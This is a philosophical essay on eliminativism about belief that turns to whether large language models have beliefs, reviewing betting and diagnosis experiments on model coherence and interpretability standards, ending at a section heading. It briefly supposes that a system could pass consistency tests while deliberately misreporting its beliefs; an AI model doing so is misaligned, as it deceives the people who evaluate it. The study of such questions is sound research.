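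A defender who gives this answer can't also say that no discovery about the brain would matter. For the belief to ensure that some suitable state occurs, such a state has to occur in a wide range of cases, and experimenters can check whether it does. Bennett allows for a different kind of discovery. A chameleon that flicks its tongue at a fly looks as if it wants the fly and thinks this will get it. If biologists found that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, the chameleon would fail the same test as the thermostat. Bennett thinks we should then withdraw the explanation, even though it had predicted the chameleon's behavior perfectly well. By his standard the explanation would never have been legitimate, because its legitimacy depends on what the mechanism is, whether or not anyone knows.

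## If the brain contains nothing like a belief, are there no beliefs?

Suppose neuroscientists eventually show that folk psychology is wrong about much of what happens in the woman's head. They find that her information about the café is stored in the same connections as everything else she knows, never takes a sentence-like form, and sometimes guides her walking without affecting what she says. An eliminativist would conclude that she never believed the café was open, while someone else might conclude that she did believe it and that people were wrong about what beliefs are like.

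In 1991, Stich noticed a gap in the usual arguments for eliminativism. Eliminativists argue that common-sense psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, and conclude that there are no beliefs. They had mostly defended the premise, but to reach the conclusion they also have to explain how wrong people can be about a thing before it counts as not existing.

### The detective's story

David Lewis gave the most carefully worked-out answer in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). He imagines a detective in a country house explaining how Mr Body died. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Body, that X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda seventeen years ago, that Y and Z conferred in a bar in Reading last week, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names, so all they know about X is that he is whoever did what the detective says X did.

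If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all this, then X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard. This follows from how the detective introduced the names, so nobody has to decide to identify them. If no three people did anything close to this, the names refer to nobody.

Lewis treats folk psychology as a story of this kind. We collect the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states respond to the senses, affect one another and produce behaviour. Let T(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) stand for all of them together, with a blank in place of the name of each mental state. The names then refer to whatever states make T true when we put them in the blanks. So if physiologists discover that a certain neural state fits the platitudes about a belief, they have discovered that the belief is that neural state.

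The names in the story can refer even if the story contains some mistakes. Suppose the detective says that Y went up to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. Nobody would infer that Y doesn't exist. Lewis's rule is that the names refer to whatever fits the story best, as long as it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well.

### How near is near enough?

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says that the boundary between terms that refer to something and terms that refer to nothing is vague. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off phlogiston, and they called a gas in which things burned unusually well "dephlogisticated air". The gas was oxygen, but their explanation of why it helped things burn was almost entirely wrong. Lewis supposes that there is no fact about whether their term referred to oxygen or to nothing.

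He thinks folk psychology is in much better shape than that. No state may fit the common-sense description of a belief perfectly, but he has no doubt that some states fit it well enough. Part of his reason is a success that is easy to overlook. The woman could have done countless bizarre things, such as putting her coat in the oven or walking to the café backwards, and folk psychology correctly predicts that people will seldom do them. This success is a good reason to think that the platitudes contain some truth, though it doesn't tell us how closely her inner states match them.

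We can't settle whether there are beliefs by counting how many of the platitudes about them are true. Much of what villagers said about a supposed witch was probably true. She lived alone, knew about herbs and had quarrelled with the neighbours. But they were wrong about the magic, and that alone meant she wasn't a witch. Atoms, on the other hand, were supposed to be indivisible, and the word even means "uncuttable", but when physicists split them, nobody concluded that there were no atoms.

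So some parts of a role matter much more than others. The sentence-like form of belief seems easy to give up, but it is much harder to give up the idea that one state responds to evidence and then combines with whatever the person wants. Suppose the state that sent the woman to the café had nothing to do with the state that made her tell a tourist it was open. Then neither state would play enough of the role the friend had in mind, and an eliminativist would have a decent case. But if a single state did both, it would seem perverse to deny that it was a belief just because it was spread across half her brain.

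### Stich changes his mind

This judgment depends on which features of belief we consider essential, and Stich came to doubt that anyone could justify such judgments in a principled way.

On a simple *description theory* of reference, a word refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of what people say using it. Stich points out that this makes eliminativism true but trivial, because nobody ever thought folk psychology was right about everything. If a few mistakes in a theory were enough to show that the things it describes don't exist, hardly anything scientists now talk about would exist either, since nearly every current theory presumably contains some mistakes.

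Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke defended a *causal-historical theory*, on which a word refers to whatever people originally attached it to, however wrong their ideas about it are. Lycan used this theory to defend belief. He expected "belief" to refer to some information-bearing inner state, and he was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense account of it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that, by the same reasoning, Lycan could say that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen. (The chemistry is a bit loose, since phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning log and oxygen combines with it. Lewis's "dephlogisticated air" is a better example.) They concluded that the right theory must be more demanding than Lycan's and less demanding than the simple description theory.

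By 1991, Stich thought there was no right theory for cases like this. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions. For example, suppose that a man survived three days inside a great fish, but the biblical story grew out of tall tales about somebody else. Most people judge that "Jonah" refers to the man the tales were about, which supports the causal-historical theory. Stich infers that a theory of reference is a piece of psychology that describes the unspoken assumptions behind judgments like this one.

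Those assumptions may not cover every case. He suggests taking a theory you accept, imagining that scientists overturn one of its claims after another, and asking at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people who try this have no clear intuition by the end. So if folk psychology is as bad as eliminativists think, it may be neither true nor false that "belief" refers to nothing. He admits he doesn't have the data to show this.

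He adds that the answer would not matter much. The causal chains that connect "water" with water, "quark" with quarks, and "Rebecca" with his daughter have little in common except that people intuitively count them all as reference. We could define a slightly different relation between words and things, which he calls REFERENCE\*, under which "believes that the café is open" applies to plenty of people. He sees no reason to care that the phrase fails to refer if it REFERS\*.

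William Ramsey replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if disagreement about reference made the distinction useless, we would also have to stop distinguishing causes from non-causes, or persons from non-persons. Eliminativists can do without an agreed theory of reference because they need only the fact that people have sometimes used words for things that turned out not to exist. Clear examples are "demon", "élan vital" and "black bile".

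This is a good answer to the claim that there is never a fact about such things, but it helps the eliminativist less than it might seem. Demons clearly don't exist and atoms clearly do, but Stich can say that belief may fall in between. The complaint that reference is unimportant seems weaker. We could invent a relation on which "demon" picks out bacteria, but it would still matter that there are no demons, because an exorcism wouldn't cure anybody. Similarly, people who ask whether the woman has a belief mostly want to know whether something in her does what a belief is supposed to do.

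Whether beliefs exist is not a question about words. In *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, Jackson (2009) describes Stich's own solution as rejecting the step that first tied the dispute to reference. Rejecting that step doesn't remove the vagueness, because there can still be borderline cases of belief, just as there are of baldness.

By 1996 Stich had also stopped rejecting the classification of mental states by their content, and thought "the jury is still out" on whether scientists could use it. In a later reply to Frances Egan, he conceded that he had never clearly explained why he changed his mind. This change is independent of his doubts about reference, since a category that scientists can't use may still have members, as the category of weeds does.

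### Between reduction and elimination

The debate began with two possible outcomes, that scientists keep belief, as they kept light, or reject it, as they rejected demons. These are the ends of a continuum. John Bickle and others have defended *revisionary materialism*, on which scientists will keep some of the common-sense picture of the mind, rework much of it and drop the rest. They might, for example, keep the idea that people store information about cafés and act on it, but drop the idea that there is always a fact about which piece of information someone acted on. Inspector Clouseau would then have beliefs about both the hotel and the train, but there might be no fact about which belief made him distrust the butler.

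Another intermediate outcome is that a category splits into several. Griffiths divides emotions into three groups. "Affect programs", such as fear and anger, are automatic responses with an evolutionary history. Higher cognitive emotions, such as jealousy and shame, depend more on thought and culture. The remaining emotions are social constructions. He argues that psychologists should stop treating these as one kind of thing, because very different mechanisms almost certainly produce them. Edouard Machery argues similarly about concepts. A person's concept of a dog might be a prototype (a summary of what dogs are typically like), a set of remembered dogs, or a small theory of what makes something a dog. Machery thinks psychologists would do better to talk about these three things separately.

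Ramsey calls this *kind dissolution* and denies that it is elimination, as in the case of weeds. He describes it as the reverse of instrumentalism, which says that there are no Xs but scientists should keep talking about them because it is useful. He also mentions critics who doubt that a mixed category is always a bad one, because if it were, psychologists would have to give up "memory" and "inference" too.

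Lewis later revised the rule that might seem to count against Ramsey here. In 1972 he thought that if two different trios both fitted the detective's story, the names X, Y and Z would refer to nobody. By that standard, there would be no beliefs if two quite different kinds of state fitted the role of belief equally well. Lewis later preferred to say that such a name is ambiguous, which better describes what people do. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that both go by the name "jade", and jewellers did not conclude from this that jade does not exist. If "desire" covers both an urge and a considered wish, as the research on "wanting" and "liking" suggests, then someone with either one still has a desire of some sort.

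### No region for reading

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about their own categories. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston introduced the term *cognitive ontology* for the set of mental functions that brain-imaging researchers look for. Ideally, each function would correspond to one brain structure and vice versa, so that researchers could predict either from the other. Dewhurst explains in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* that the functions researchers actually use don't match brain structures one-to-one.

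Price and Friston's main example is a patch on the underside of the brain, the left posterior lateral fusiform. It is active when people read words, sort pictures of animals, and, more generally, process information from sight or touch. Price and Friston suggested describing it as having a single, broader function, "sensorimotor integration". Critics objected that this label is too broad to explain anything and that a region may do different things in different tasks.

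Even if reading, attention and belief have no place in the best classification of brain functions, Dewhurst thinks eliminativism follows only if folk psychology was meant to describe those functions. In his view, people use folk psychology to interpret and predict the behavior of whole persons, by ascribing dispositions to them rather than describing mechanisms. They also use much more than belief and desire, including character traits, social norms and stories about people's lives. The two classifications have different purposes, so neither can refute the other.

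Dewhurst is surely right about the simplest version of the threat. A neuroscientist who found no region dedicated to reading would not conclude that nobody can read. But mice that came to fear a box after experimenters reactivated the right cells seem to be evidence that something in them works rather like a belief, and someone who thinks no discovery about mechanisms could count against belief can't very well cite this one in its favour. His proposal also does little to help the friend if the friend meant that something inside the woman made her put on her coat.

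### Can anyone claim that there are no beliefs?

Many philosophers have thought that eliminativism can be rejected more quickly, because it refutes itself. In the simplest version of this objection, asserting something means expressing a belief in it, so an eliminativist who asserts that there are no beliefs shows that she has at least one.

Liars assert things they don't believe, so the objector should restrict the objection to sincere assertion. Even then, as Patricia Churchland and others have replied, the thesis that there are no beliefs isn't contradictory. At worst, the eliminativist disproves it by asserting it, and she does that only if assertion requires belief. That is the sort of common-sense assumption she rejects. Suppose one of Rorty's witch doctors held that people can speak only when a demon moves their tongues. He could try to refute any visitor who denied that demons exist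 by pointing out that the visitor was speaking. The visitor would be right to reject this argument, but he would still have to explain how people speak.

Paul Boghossian's version is harder to answer. He argued in 1990 that the best arguments against mental content have little to do with minds and would work equally well against the content of sentences. A belief or sentence has content, in the relevant sense, when it has a *truth condition*, a way the world must be for it to be true. So an eliminativist who denies that any thought has content should also deny that any sentence does, including "There are no beliefs". But she also wants to say that folk psychology is false, which it can't be if its sentences have no truth conditions.

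She might adopt a *deflationary* theory of truth, on which calling a sentence true just repeats it. To say that "Snow is white" is true is only to say that snow is white. Boghossian replies that, on this theory, every meaningful statement automatically has truth conditions, so she can't say that some meaningful statements lack them.

Michael Devitt and Georges Rey answer that Boghossian assumes that meaning consists in truth conditions, an assumption many eliminativists would reject. They accept that an eliminativist would then have the daunting task of building another theory of meaning. In their view, that makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

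Rosenberg tries to start on the task with a model of signalling that Brian Skyrms developed from Lewis's. Suppose one animal can see whether a predator is in the sky or on the ground and another can't. The first makes one of two noises at random, and the second runs at random to one of two hiding places. If they repeat whatever worked, they can end up using each noise for one predator, although neither intended to tell the other anything. Skyrms showed with proofs and computer simulations that natural selection can produce signalling like this even in microorganisms. Rosenberg thinks that human language grew out of similar beginnings and that the meaning of a sentence is a useful illusion.

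He points out that philosophers have never agreed on what property truth is, and that a hundred years of attempts to explain it have failed because of paradoxes such as "This sentence is false." So he thinks Boghossian is too confident that a richer account of truth is available.

Rosenberg admits that this isn't enough. If usefulness were the only standard, folk psychology would win easily, because talking about what others believe and want has helped people coordinate far more than denying that there are beliefs. He needs a way to say that neuroscience is better than folk psychology, and he concedes that he can't simply call one true and the other false. He therefore proposes that some as yet unknown property explains why the best scientific theories predict so well and keep improving. He calls this property "eurt", which is "true" backwards, and its opposite "eslaf".

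This names the problem, but it is hard to see how Rosenberg can solve it without content. A theory predicts well if what it predicts happens. For that to make sense, the marks in a neuroscientist's notebook have to predict one thing and not another, for example that the rat will turn left. Rosenberg could try to explain this by how scientists use the marks, but he hasn't yet done so.

The simple objection therefore fails, but Boghossian's still needs an answer, which eliminativists like Rosenberg have not given. Eliminativists can avoid it by accepting that sentences and brain states have content and denying only that brains store it in the separate, individually active pieces that folk psychology requires. Then there is no puzzle about what their thesis means. But once they accept that the woman has inner states that are about the café and help to get her there, they have to explain why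 those states are not close enough to beliefs to count as beliefs.

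## Do beliefs predict what language models do?

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which have billions of weights, far more than Network A, and can discuss almost any subject. People who use a chatbot soon start saying that it thinks a restaurant is open, or that it wrongly believes today is Tuesday.

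Fodor would want to look inside a language model before agreeing that it has a belief. For Dennett, it is enough that attributing the belief to the model predicts what it does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply a view like Dennett's, called *interpretationism*, to chatbots in *What does ChatGPT want?* They define it as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

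This is stricter than it may sound, because the predictions have to cover new situations. Anyone could "predict" a chatbot's past answers from a list of them, but couldn't use the list to predict its answer to a new question. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient a 15% chance of having kidney disease. So far, we know only that it produced those words, but if it believes them, it should also recommend a test when a doctor wants to test everyone whose risk is above 10%, and turn down a bet that makes sense only if the risk is above 33%. A belief therefore has to connect answers that nobody connected in advance, much as Bennett's hunting animal had to respond to clues nobody had seen it use.

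### Sixteen questions about one patient

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on this idea. They used 500 cases from each of three domains, and every case involved a yes-or-no fact that the model could not be sure of.

- *Kidney disease.* The model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey. Does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
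- *Werewolf.* The model reads part of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. Is a particular player one?
- *Forecasting.* The model reads about a social science experiment that compares two conditions. Was the average result higher in the first?

Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 separate prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the answer was to be yes, one as a number, one on a five-point scale, and one as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 presented four decisions in three ways each. For example, in one prompt they told the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 10%. In another, they said that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, they offered a bet that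 would win nine points if the patient was sick and lose one point if not. Anyone who wants the best result on average should answer all three the same way, saying yes if the chance of disease is above 10%.

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one hidden number per case, *z*, could account for all 16 answers. They interpret *z*, which lies between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes.

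This would be trivial if *z* could be related to the answers in any way at all, since a single number with enough decimal places can encode any list of answers. They therefore allow only simple relations. The probability that the model states must equal *z* on average. For a decision *j*, the chance of a yes must obey this equation:

logit Pr(yes to *j*, given *z*) = *α<sub>j</sub>* + *β<sub>j</sub>* × logit(*z*)

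The *logit* of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is 0 when *p* is 50% and negative when *p* is lower. Because *β<sub>j</sub>* must be positive, a higher *z* makes a yes more likely. The two constants together determine the tipping point, the *z* at which yes and no are equally likely. A larger *β<sub>j</sub>* makes the switch from no to yes more sudden.

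One of the patients is a 70-year-old man of normal weight who reports no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. Suppose that a model's *z* for him is 0.15 and that *β* is 3 for every decision (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that the model follows instructions exactly, so its tipping point is the threshold set in the prompt. For the 10% threshold, the right-hand side of the equation is then 3 × (logit 0.15 − logit 0.10), or 3 × (−1.735 + 2.197), which is about 1.39. This gives an 80% chance that the model recommends screening. The table gives the results for all four thresholds.

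| Screen if the risk is at least | Equivalent bet | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | win 19 points or lose 1 | 97% |
| 10% | win 9 points or lose 1 | 80% |
| 20% | win 4 points or lose 1 | 26% |
| 33.3% | win 2 points or lose 1 | 4% |

An observer can also infer *z* from the model's answers. If the model answers yes at 5% and 10% but no at 20% and 33.3%, its *z* is probably between 0.10 and 0.20, and she should expect it to state a probability of about 15% when a prompt asks for one. If it states 60% instead, and its answers often conflict like this, the hypothesis that it has a degree of belief about the patient is not much use.

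### How well the hidden number predicts

The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants for each model and domain from most of the cases, and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. In the test cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

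The main measure was *concordance*, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Scores were much lower for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made almost no difference.

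An interpretationist should care more about what happened in unfamiliar settings. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from two of the three ways of presenting a decision and used them to predict answers to the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became significantly less accurate for weaker ones. So an observer who had seen one of the most capable models deal only with thresholds and costs, in the kidney and Werewolf cases, could predict quite well which bets about social science experiments it would accept.

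The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that a dislike of risk could explain this. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models. A weaker model's answers go up and down together, but the numbers don't match. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even such a model may have degrees of belief, but that these don't necessarily take the form of probabilities.

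The experiment also suggests a simpler way to predict what a model will do, which is to ask it how likely something is. For the best models, the single answer to "Estimate the probability" had more than 90% of the predictive power that *z* had when Smolin and Wilder inferred it from all the other answers. The method works less well with weak models.

The strongest models moved their tipping points close to where the prompt told them to, whether it mentioned thresholds, costs or bets. Perhaps *z* measures something cruder than belief, such as how alarming a profile sounds. A model more inclined to say yes about alarming patients would give answers that rose and fell together, but that inclination wouldn't explain why the tipping points moved as the prompt directed.

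It is harder to dismiss the worry that the model may have had no lasting belief about the man. Every prompt included an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering, so a strong model could have worked out his risk from scratch each time and compared it with the threshold, without anything that deserves to be called a belief about him existing between answers. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a belief is a lasting inner state, but not for an interpretationist, because the predictions are the same either way.

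### Only behaviour-level counterfactuals

The results support counterfactuals such as "if the prompt had offered a bet at nine to one, the model would have taken it", but not counterfactuals about what the model would have done if an engineer had changed ten thousand of its weights. In this respect, Smolin and Wilder's observer is no better off than the woman's friend. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that a language model believes anything.

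Even the behavioural evidence is somewhat indirect. To learn what a model would do if it believed the man's risk was only 5%, the researchers looked at other patients for whom its *z* was about 0.05. This is reasonable if only *z* matters, which is what they were testing, but they did not intervene on the model's belief about the man and observe the result.

No number of such prompts could distinguish two systems that give the same answers for different reasons, like Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine and change the systems' internal activity.

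### Models that bet against themselves

Other researchers have found language models much less coherent. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In one experiment, Pal and colleagues used real patient records to test whether models revise their probabilities consistently when given new evidence. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of diabetes at 20%, and estimates that her glucose reading is four times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without it. By Bayes' theorem, which determines how much evidence should change a probability, the model should move to 50% when given the reading. If it moves only to 25%, its estimates are inconsistent. Even the most consistent model, Llama, typically gave a probability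 about 24 percentage points away from the one its other answers implied, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by about 50. Every model except GPT-4o made worse predictions of the diagnosis when given more of the patient's measurements.

In a second experiment, researchers asked the models how likely various future events were, showed them the odds on a prediction market, and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet on the side its stated probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. A forecaster might reasonably move her estimate some way towards the market's odds after seeing them, which should make her bet smaller but not reverse it. Most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin, so they generally knew how to bet.

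The bets were still consistent with one another. When Pal and colleagues changed the formula for scoring winnings, the models mostly kept betting in the same directions. So something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, though it wasn't the probability the models had stated. An interpretationist who took the bets to reveal a model's real belief would have to explain why the model's own report of that belief was so inaccurate.

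Yamin, Tang and colleagues, again including Wilder, looked for a subtler mismatch in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease. If that figure reflects all the information the model uses about their risk, the patients it diagnoses with heart disease should be no more likely to have it than the rest. If they are more likely to have it, the model's decisions contain information that its stated belief leaves out.

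All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but mostly by small margins. Using a model's decision along with its stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error in predicting a patient's true condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by about 5% or 6% for the other models. The models' decisions also usually moved in the right direction as the stated risk went up. The only clear exception was Llama on children with fever.

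Passing these tests would not prove much either. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a system that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first one, because its decisions would contain no information. A clever enough system could also pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, as the dedicated actor does.

A believer may not have to obey Bayes' theorem. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways a language model can take account of evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong. For example, if a model overestimates how strongly a glucose reading points to diabetes, it will do better by reacting to the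 reading less than Bayes' theorem requires given its own probabilities.

These findings conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they seem to. Pal and colleagues told the models in the diabetes experiment to answer with only a single letter, whereas Smolin and Wilder let theirs reason first. This difference probably matters a lot, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models that do not reason before answering fail to update accurately even in simple cases. More capable models also tend to be more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found this among models that had completed only the first stage of training, and *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question several times.

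People are incoherent too, but we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. On an interpretationist view, incoherence counts against a belief only insofar as it makes the belief useless for prediction. By that standard, GPT-4o's stated probabilities about future events were not beliefs that guided its bets, though GPT-5's stated probabilities about patients come much closer to being beliefs of that kind.

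### Should anyone say that a chatbot believes things?

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call people *inflationists* if they think at least some mental descriptions of language models are accurate, and *deflationists* if they think none are. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are thoroughgoing inflationists. They give a general defence of the view that these systems have minds, but take no position on whether the systems are conscious.

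Murray Shanahan is more cautious. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), he warns against taking words like "knows" and "believes" at face value when the underlying system predicts which words are likely to come next. If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model adds "Neil Armstrong", its answer shows which words tend to follow that phrase in human writing, and saying that the model has a view about what happened in 1969 is a further claim.

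Shanahan is right that the step needs an argument. But "predicting the next word" describes the task engineers set the model and doesn't specify what the model must do to perform it well. To produce suitable words after 16 different prompts about one patient, a model may need something like an estimate of his risk.

A common argument for deflationism starts from the models' mistakes. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to a tutor who begins to suspect that a student has memorised the answers, because the student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. Similarly, a language model with a certain ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one of these tasks, we should be less confident that the ability explains its successes.

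They reply that a failure may have some other cause. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but this is usually because the software converts text into chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model receives it. The mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes, such as judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone, but psychologists don't conclude from this that people can't think about probability.

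This reply is fair in general, but each use of it requires identifying an obstacle between the ability and the performance. There is a known obstacle for the letters in "strawberry", but nobody has identified one that would explain why a model that can bet sensibly on a coin bets against its own forecasts.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a *modest inflationism*. They say people's habit of ascribing mental states to chatbots is some evidence that the chatbots have them, unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. They apply this only to states that don't require much, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, and recommend greater caution about conscious experience. They also think that scientists who ascribe mental states to language models should be taken literally unless someone offers a better reading, so a fictionalist like Toon would have to give an argument that the scientists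 are only pretending.

Churchland would answer that people once found it just as natural to call the wind angry. Still, doing so never helped anyone predict anything as specific as which of four bets a model would accept. Modest inflationism's weaker point is its assumption that belief requires little. If Dennett is right about belief, the assumption is true and Smolin and Wilder have supplied much of the evidence. If Fodor is right, belief requires a lot, and what people naturally say about chatbots is hardly evidence.

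### Whose belief is it?

Suppose two people ask the same language model about the 70-year-old man at the same moment. One conversation ends with a risk estimate of 10% and the other with 30%. It is hard to say what "the model" believes about him. Both conversations use the same weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. They differ only in their text so far, and each new word depends on both that text and the weights.

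Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They chose 30 cases in each domain and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the answer was to be yes, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage. The preceding passage typically explained about half of the variation among the 25 answers for a case. If the passages made no difference, answers after the same passage would vary as much as answers after different ones.

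They also gave the model all 16 prompts after each of several passages. An observer predicting some of the answers generally did better, sometimes much better, with other answers that followed the same passage than with answers that followed a different passage about the same patient. But the answers from the different passage still helped somewhat. So the model's behaviour is predicted partly by something common to every conversation and partly by something specific to the current one.

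Swapping one passage for another while keeping the patient the same is also closer to an intervention than anything in the main experiment, but it isn't a clean one. A passage that ends by calling kidney disease unlikely might lead the model to write "do not screen" because those words go together, whatever estimate it would otherwise have reached. Smolin and Wilder did not try the branching experiment on their strongest models.

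Other studies give some support to the idea that the thing that has beliefs is a single conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that the probabilities models give across different conversations frequently break the basic rules of probability, while stronger models mostly follow them within one dialogue. But this consistency may not last through a long conversation, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way but get worse at it as an interaction goes on.

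*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests the same thing with a game of twenty questions. The experimenters tell a model to choose something secretly, keep to its choice and answer yes-or-no questions about it. A person playing this game has the answer in mind from the start, but a model's choice appears nowhere in the text of the conversation, so the model could give consistent answers without ever having chosen anything.

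The believer might also be a character the model plays. Companies train a model to write as a helpful assistant with a certain personality, and users can ask it to play other parts. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses whether such characters have beliefs of their own. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks they do not, and that users merely project minds onto them. He points out that several models may together produce one character's side of a conversation. This seems a better reason to deny that the character is any one model than to deny that there is a stable pattern in what the character says and does.

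In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) think there are three leading candidates for a language model's mind, if it has one. The first is the *virtual instance*, roughly the processing that produces one conversation. They support this view by citing attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on its processing of earlier text as it handles each new word, which gives a conversation something like psychological continuity. The other two candidates are personas. A persona could count as a separate mind in each conversation, or as one mind across all the conversations in which the same model adopts it. For both persona views, they cite research that finds traces of personas in models' internal activity.

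In the case of the man's kidneys, the choice of believer makes a practical difference. If each conversation is a separate believer, one puts his risk at 10% and another puts it at 30%, and neither contradicts itself. If the believer is a persona that exists across conversations, it has given two incompatible answers. An interpretationist can choose whichever candidate gives the best predictions, and may well choose differently for different questions. The model's answer about who first walked on the Moon probably hardly varies between conversations, so ascribing that belief to the model as a whole does little harm.

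Predictions will not always settle the matter, though. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes two opposing pictures of what lies behind its Assistant character. In one, the language model is like an alien creature wearing a mask, and it plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In the other, the model is like a computer running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. Anthropic is unsure how completely its account of personas explains how such systems behave. The Assistant could give the same 16 answers about the patient in either case, and one value of *z* would fit them equally well whether it belonged to the underlying model or to the Assistant.

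## Do changes inside a language model reveal what it believes?

Telling Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally apart means looking inside them, and it is much easier to look inside a language model than a brain. An engineer can record every number a model computes on its way to an answer, change some of them, and run the same prompt again with everything else unchanged, then compare the two results. A surgeon who altered the woman's neurons could not make this comparison, because he could never rerun the same morning without the alteration.

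A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, which then passes through many layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly using information from earlier words. The model predicts the next word from the last word's list after the final layer. The numbers in these lists, called *activations*, vary with the prompt, while the model's weights stay the same.

### Four standards for a belief

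Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this access makes up for how little a model's behaviour reveals. For example, they doubt that a model's bets are good evidence of what it believes, because it can't collect its winnings. This may be too pessimistic, since the strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested bet much as their stated probabilities implied. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting an internal state as belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

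- *Accuracy.* On settled questions that the model ought to be able to answer, the state should mostly mark truths as true. Otherwise it can't help to explain why the model does so well.
- *Coherence.* If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- *Uniformity.* The model should mark truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
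- *Use.* The model should rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

Researchers can check the first three conditions by recording activations, but use is a counterfactual condition. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, shift it towards false, and run the prompt again. If the state was guiding the answer, the model should now recommend the newspaper. If it still recommends the umbrella, it was probably relying on something else. If it recommends the apple, the change may have broken more than one belief. The state's content predicts one particular mistake, as we would want it to in the surgeon's experiment on the woman.

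The prediction also depends on the model's goal. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, an honest adviser and a deceiver both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein know of no test that works across all tasks for whether a model uses a representation. In one of the tests they describe, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, altered the activations that seemed to encode truth, and checked whether the answers got worse. This test gives some evidence of use, but a state that only controls whether the model writes "true" or "false" would also pass it. Such a state would be less likely to explain a change in the model's advice about umbrellas.

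### Reading without using

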